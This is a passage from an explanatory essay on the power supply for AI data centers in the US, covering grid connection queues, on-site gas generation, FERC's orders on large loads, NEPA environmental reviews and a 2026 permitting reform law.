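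After California purged its queue, its grid operator signed a record volume of agreements in 2025, more than 30 GW, as Gillett would predict. The evidence from PJM fits Potter's view better, because most of the projects NRDC examined there faced more than three years of transmission construction after clearing the queue. How soon California's newly approved plants start operating will settle the question, but that won't be known for several years. Texas seems to support Gillett strongly, but it also lets power prices rise higher in a shortage, so its connection rule may not fully explain its results.

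### Data centers that can switch off

Gillett's second idea also works for large loads. A data center could connect early if it agreed to leave the grid at peak demand and run on its own backup. He cites an estimate that most of the US could take on 76 GW of new load if that load disconnected for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Each interruption would last a few hours at most, short enough for batteries to cover. He puts the price of four-hour batteries at $1,300 per kilowatt, so covering a 1 GW site would cost $1.3 billion.

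That is cheap compared with the $10 billion in revenue that Nvidia's chief executive says such a site loses by opening a quarter late. It also partly answers Potter's point that data center demand is nearly constant, because the computers can keep running while the site draws no power from the grid. However, the national total doesn't guarantee that the line to any particular site has spare capacity, and an owner has to trust that the 22 hours without grid power won't grow to 200.

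### Making power on site

A data center can also avoid most of the waiting by generating its own power behind the meter. Fist and Datta argued for this in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024), the second part of the Institute for Progress series. They expected American generation to grow by about 5 GW a year, so one 5 GW cluster would use a full year of the country's growth. Transformers took one to two years to arrive, and transmission lines took far longer. They concluded that on-site generation was the most viable way to build such a cluster within five years. Existing nuclear plants could supply some of the power at first, followed by gas turbines and, later, small reactors and geothermal plants. They also expected companies to spread a cluster over several campuses so that no single site needed all the power, though a slow link between campuses can delay the whole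 training run.

They also saw legal obstacles. Opponents were challenging Amazon's plan to draw power directly from a nuclear plant, arguing that it would raise costs for other customers. Some states also require companies that generate their own power to register as utilities.

In practice, companies have used more improvised power sources. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it brought in 422 MW of gas turbines. In Construction Physics' *Reading List 10/25/25* (2025), Potter described how ProEnergy rebuilds old jet engines as generators. An enlarged turbine section turns the engine's thrust into rotation, and each machine supplies 48 MW. ProEnergy had sold 21 of them, just over 1 GW in total, to two data center projects, and expected them to run for five to seven years until the sites got grid connections. Potter also wrote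 about powerships, which are power plants built into the hulls of ships.

By February 2026 the research firm Cleanview had counted 56 GW of data center capacity with on-site power, about 30 percent of the US total, according to Energy Central's *Bypassing the Grid*. Three quarters of the new generating capacity would burn fossil fuels. Goldman Sachs expects on-site plants to meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data center demand through 2030, as reported in CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), at SemiAnalysis, say the grid still serves most data centers, but forecast that by 2028 more than half of those added each year will have on-site power.

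Some of these projects will not be built. Nine tenths of those in Cleanview's count had appeared within the previous year, and a list of plans deserves as much suspicion as a list of queue requests. SemiAnalysis itself describes growing labor shortages, trouble with financing, and worries about keeping a site running without the grid as backup, and it reports that a secondhand market is emerging for turbines from failed projects.

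Whether the bypass refutes Potter depends on how literally one takes "binding constraint". A combined-cycle gas plant, the efficient kind, costs about $2,500 per kilowatt by Gillett's figures, or $2.5 billion for 1 GW, excluding fuel and spare units. By the Nvidia estimate, a data center would bring in that much revenue by opening about three weeks earlier. Revenue isn't profit, but even at a tenth of that estimate, opening eight months earlier would cover the plant's cost, and a grid connection can take years. A company with that kind of money can pay to bypass the queue, so the grid isn't an absolute limit for it.

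Generating power on site instead of connecting to the grid is still expensive. According to Cleanview, developers are using gas generators strapped to semitrucks because efficient turbines are largely unavailable. Few developers would choose these generators if they could get a grid connection, so Potter's claim about the grid still holds in that grid limits add cost and delay. His broader claim, that electricity from any source limits construction, now depends on whether developers can get equipment and labor. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that shortages at the big turbine makers were far easier to get around than many had feared, which is evidence against the broader claim. That claim will gain support if projects with financing and chips start failing because they can't find turbines or crews.

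### FERC's orders on large loads

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC for rules to connect large loads to the transmission system in a timely and orderly way. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by ordering the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for large loads (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). It did not issue the single national rule the department wanted, according to Goldberg's *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (2026).

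FERC's preliminary view was that the operators' existing terms may be unjust and unreasonable because they don't deal adequately with large loads, including those beside power plants. It gave the operators until August 17 to respond on five categories of reform, Linklaters reports. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* adds that the operators had 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation to serve large loads. This requirement links the two queues, since approving a data center faster achieves little if the plants meant to supply it are still waiting to connect.

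The orders don't change any operator's terms by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. They also don't cover the main Texas grid, home of the Stargate campus at Abilene, or utilities outside the six regions, though FERC may address those utilities later.

FERC had already acted in individual regions. In December 2025 it told PJM to write clear rules for large customers at or near power plants, the kind of arrangement that was in legal dispute when Fist and Datta wrote. In January and June 2026 it approved special procedures for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

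By late August, data center companies were fighting utilities at FERC over the terms of service, an issue that faster studies would not settle. Utility Dive (2026) reports that Microsoft argued that agreements for its planned data centers in Wisconsin failed to protect other customers, and that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using monopoly power to block a data center in Illinois.

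## Environmental review and permits

A company can usually build a data center on private land without federal environmental review. The power lines and plants that supply it are more likely to need one, because they more often use federal land or need federal approval. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to review environmental effects before they act. Potter explained the law in a 2022 essay, *How NEPA Works*, and soon afterwards in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Brian Potter*.

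### Why the reviews got so long

NEPA applies to "major federal actions", which include what agencies build themselves and the permits, land rights and money they give to others. Agencies handle most actions with a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally have little effect and need almost no analysis. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment. An action likely to have significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement.

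Under federal rules from 1978, an environmental assessment was generally supposed to be shorter than 75 pages and an impact statement shorter than 150. Potter told the podcast that the average impact statement had reached about 660 pages and took around four and a half years. According to TechInformed, a White House council found the same average time, and a quarter of its cases took more than six years.

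Potter blames much of the length on lawsuits. Under NEPA, an agency can approve an environmentally harmful project as long as it has documented the harm thoroughly. Opponents therefore sue over gaps in the document, and a judge decides whether the agency took a "hard look" at the harm. Agency staff can't predict which gap a judge will object to, so they try to leave no gaps.

The Smokey Wire, a blog about national forests, reprinted some of Potter's examples in *Brian Potter's "How NEPA Works"* (2022). In 1995, eight scientists wrote a paper on logging after wildfires for an environmental group. No journal published it, yet the US Forest Service lost four lawsuits because its records didn't show that it had considered the paper properly, though it won two others. After that, a careful planner would discuss the paper even where it was irrelevant, and explain why it didn't apply. Some groups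 later sent the agency lists of more than 100 papers.

The essay also quotes a mining executive who said that an impact statement for a mine took about 18 months and cost up to $300,000 in the mid-1980s, but by 2005 could take five to eight years and cost $7 million to $8 million or more. Consumer prices less than doubled over that period.

Potter thinks a law should either discourage something harmful or help people coordinate, as the rule about which side of the road to drive on does. In his view NEPA does neither, and it adds uncertainty that makes projects hard to plan. He says the evidence on whether it has helped the environment is very unclear, which is a weaker claim than saying it hasn't helped. The benefits are hard to count. For example, if a developer moves a road away from a wetland because a review is coming, statistics about delay won't include that change.

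The blogger at The Smokey Wire thought Potter had explained the problem with lawsuits very well, but some readers disagreed. One suspected that the judges had only faulted the Forest Service for not explaining why the wildfire paper didn't apply, and had never endorsed the paper. Another wrote that an agency can easily defend excellent work in court.

Lawsuits can delay energy projects even when agencies win. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group, found that agencies won 71 percent of appeals court cases over energy projects between 2013 and 2022, but litigation delayed the projects by an average of 3.9 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Cases that reach an appeals court are among the longest, so a typical lawsuit probably causes a shorter delay. Joule Post also cites a Resources for the Future study of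 wind and solar projects that needed full impact statements. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, while the rest took 38, though some of that gap may exist because opponents choose to challenge the most difficult projects.

### Three projects, three kinds of permit

A 100 MW data center on private farmland, next to a substation with spare capacity, needs no federal land, money or permit, so NEPA can't delay it. The county can still delay it by refusing to rezone the land. The owner also needs an air permit for backup diesel generators or gas turbines, usually from a state or local agency. That permit is issued under the federal Clean Air Act, but Congress exempted actions under that act from NEPA. TechInformed reports that in December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency gathered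 its air permit guidance for data centers on one web page.

NEPA would apply if the owner wanted to fill a wetland on the site, because that can require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill*, Davidson (2026) reported in March that the Protect American AI Act, a separate House bill, would limit lawsuits over data center permits like this one. The text published by the House Judiciary Committee (2026) limits only claims over permits issued by federal agencies, so the bill would not affect a county's refusal.

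In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), an Interior Department agency that manages much of the land in the West, approved the first AI data center on public land, near Boulder City, Nevada. The city had already voted against having it on city land. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, a piece for the campaign group Center for Western Priorities, that BLM held no comment period and prepared no new review. It amended the permission it had given for a solar farm in 2023 to let the developer replace the panels with an 80-acre data center, batteries and biodiesel generators.

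An Interior Department appeals board halted the project on September 1, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands* (2026). Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the board thought environmental groups could probably show that reusing the solar farm's review violated NEPA. BLM then asked a judge to set aside the approval so that it could reconsider. The agency lost time by skipping a review in this case, since the project was still in dispute six months after the approval, according to the latest account, WTXL's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

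BLM may also have used the wrong kind of approval. The 1976 law on rights-of-way lists uses such as pipelines, roads and power lines, but not data centers, and Groetzinger argues that a commercial lease would fit better. The choice of approval matters for at least 16 more applications, including one for a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho.

NEPA matters most for transmission lines that cross federal land. Even if only 20 miles of a 300-mile route are on federal land, the developer needs permission for those miles, and a lawsuit over them can hold up the whole line. Shortening the review speeds up the line only if the review takes longer than the state approvals and land purchases that run at the same time. If the review takes four and a half years and the other work takes six, cutting the review to two years would save no time. If the other work takes three years, the same cut would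 save a year and a half.

Potter's main remedy for state vetoes is a permit from FERC. Because that permit is a federal action, it can require NEPA review of a line that never touches federal land. Moving permitting to FERC without also reforming NEPA could shift the delay from the states to the federal government.

### Potter's reforms and his colleagues' compute zones

On the podcast, Potter's first suggestion was to treat energy technologies equally. Oil and gas drilling already had many exclusions from full review, and he wanted similar ones for wind, solar and large transmission lines. He acknowledged that exclusions carry a risk, since one could link those for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

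By 2024 Potter thought that courts should keep hearing lawsuits brought in good faith but block those meant only to obstruct, and that Congress should pair this change with transmission reform. But motive is hard to test. A group that wants to stop a power line can still find a real error in the project's impact statement, and a judge can't easily dismiss a correct complaint because the group has other aims.

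Fist and Datta went much further in 2025, proposing "special compute zones" in the last part of IFP's series on AI infrastructure. In these zones, companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW each. The zones could use federal land, where local governments have little control, or places with existing nuclear plants, retiring coal plants or good geothermal prospects. An "AI infrastructure czar" would coordinate the federal agencies involved.

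Their plan relies heavily on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. They would use it to speed up permits and to relieve shortages of equipment such as gas turbines. They also want new categorical exclusions for federal financing. A federal loan can count as a federal action, so a loan meant to get a geothermal plant built sooner may trigger an environmental review that a private loan would not.

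In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against hackers backed by foreign governments, with help from US intelligence agencies. Fist and Datta argue that companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and any company that spends enough on it risks falling behind. The useful incentive the government can offer is speed, because cheap power alone would be a weak one. By Fist and Datta's figures, a leading AI chip in 2024 cost about $11,250 a year, including its share of the data center, and the electricity to run it cost about 5 percent of that, or roughly $560.

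The plan's weak point is that a company able to install its own turbines on private land doesn't need a zone and can avoid the security conditions. The plan works only while the zones are clearly faster than the alternatives.

Parts of the plan became policy, with different conditions. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centers. Fist and Datta objected that his order lacked a full plan for permits, allowed only clean energy, and required too little security. They urged Trump to replace it with an order that allowed natural gas. Trump's order of July 2025 directed the Interior Department to identify public land for data centers. Even when land is available, how an agency may approve a project on it can be disputed, as in Boulder City.

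### From deadlines to limits on lawsuits

Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement, and to limit the length of both documents. Potter had warned in his interview that deadlines could backfire. If a rare plant flowers for only two weeks each spring and the deadline falls in winter, the agency has to publish without knowing whether the plant grows there. Opponents can then sue over the missing information, and the lawsuit may take longer than waiting for spring would have.

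The Supreme Court reduced that risk in 2025 with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway for carrying oil. According to a memo by the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026), the Court held that the impact statement did not have to cover the drilling and refining at either end of the railway. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers and how well it describes the effects. The same reasoning could let an agency study a power line without studying every power plant that might use it.

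The 2026 permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), goes further. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, down from as many as six years. For projects whose comment periods come after the signing, they can sue only over an issue they raised in their own comments, and they must claim direct harm. If they win, the court can send the review back for correction, but the project may continue in the meantime.

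Joule Post calls the shorter filing period the sharpest change. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, thinks 150 days is plenty because people who have followed a review usually sue quickly. He is probably right, and the limit on what a court can do matters more. Opponents could once win by delaying construction until the developer gave up. Now a developer can keep building while the agency corrects the review document, though suits under other laws can still stop a project.

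If Potter is right about why reviews grew, they should now get shorter. Bookbinder also expects shorter reviews but sees them as a disaster, since an agency that risks nothing has every reason to make "absolutely minimal effort". The two disagree about how useful the extra pages were. Potter's examples show that some were useless, but they can't establish how many.

The new law also goes beyond Potter's 2024 position, because it weakens sincere lawsuits along with obstructive ones. If a court finds after two years that an agency overlooked serious damage from a power line, the developer may already have built most of the line, and correcting the environmental review won't restore the land.

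Other provisions would keep more projects out of long reviews. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists some of them in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which covers the bill as senators introduced it. That version allowed agencies to combine exclusions for one project and to accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own. Bookbinder notes that it also barred the head of an agency that missed a deadline from traveling more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had finished. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures, so new reviews will not show the effect right away.

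Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both opponents' claim that the law was really for data centers and some supporters' claim that it wouldn't help them at all. Faster approval of lines and power plants helps large customers, but the law also makes data centers pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Groetzinger's *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (2026) reports that Oregon's senators held up a Senate vote while trying to keep data centers off public land. The Senate passed the bill the next day.

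### Lost safeguards, investors and neighbors

House Democratic leaders said the bill "guts" NEPA, eliminates judicial review and undermines the sovereignty of Native American tribes. Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026) reports that critics also say it reduces the tribes' role in historic preservation reviews. Supporters point out that it writes public comment into NEPA, as IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) explains. So people will have a firmer right to comment, but an agency will risk less by ignoring them. Bookbinder adds that long reviews gave local groups time to organize, and that a fast review takes away that time even if the agency replies to every comment.

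The law's protection for permits that agencies have already issued is also disputed. Renewable energy companies wanted it because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects. Bookbinder objects that, under the bill as introduced, an agency could never make a permit stricter, whatever it later learned about the project. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised legal concerns. C2ES Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, hired a law firm to analyze those concerns and conceded that the states had asked hard questions.

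Faster permits also don't make a power plant profitable. For example, suppose a plant costs $1 billion and would earn $90 million a year for 30 years. That income is worth about $1.01 billion today to an investor who wants an 8 percent return, so the plant is barely worth building. If the investor wants 10 percent, the income is worth only about $850 million, and the plant won't get built even if permits come quickly.

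Fist and Datta argue, however, that investors demand higher returns when they can't tell how long permits will take, so a predictable process could make some plants viable again. But an investor who worries that the data center will close before the plant has paid for itself needs a long contract more than a quick permit. This objection is weaker when an AI company pays for the plant itself, since opening the data center early can be worth more than the plant costs.

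Local opposition is the hardest problem for federal reformers to address. In Heatmap News' polling, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, and disputes have broken out in hundreds of towns. BAAJA's rules on who pays for grid connections may reassure people who fear higher electricity bills, but they won't do much for people who object to the noise or the loss of farmland. A county board that shares those objections can still refuse to rezone the land.
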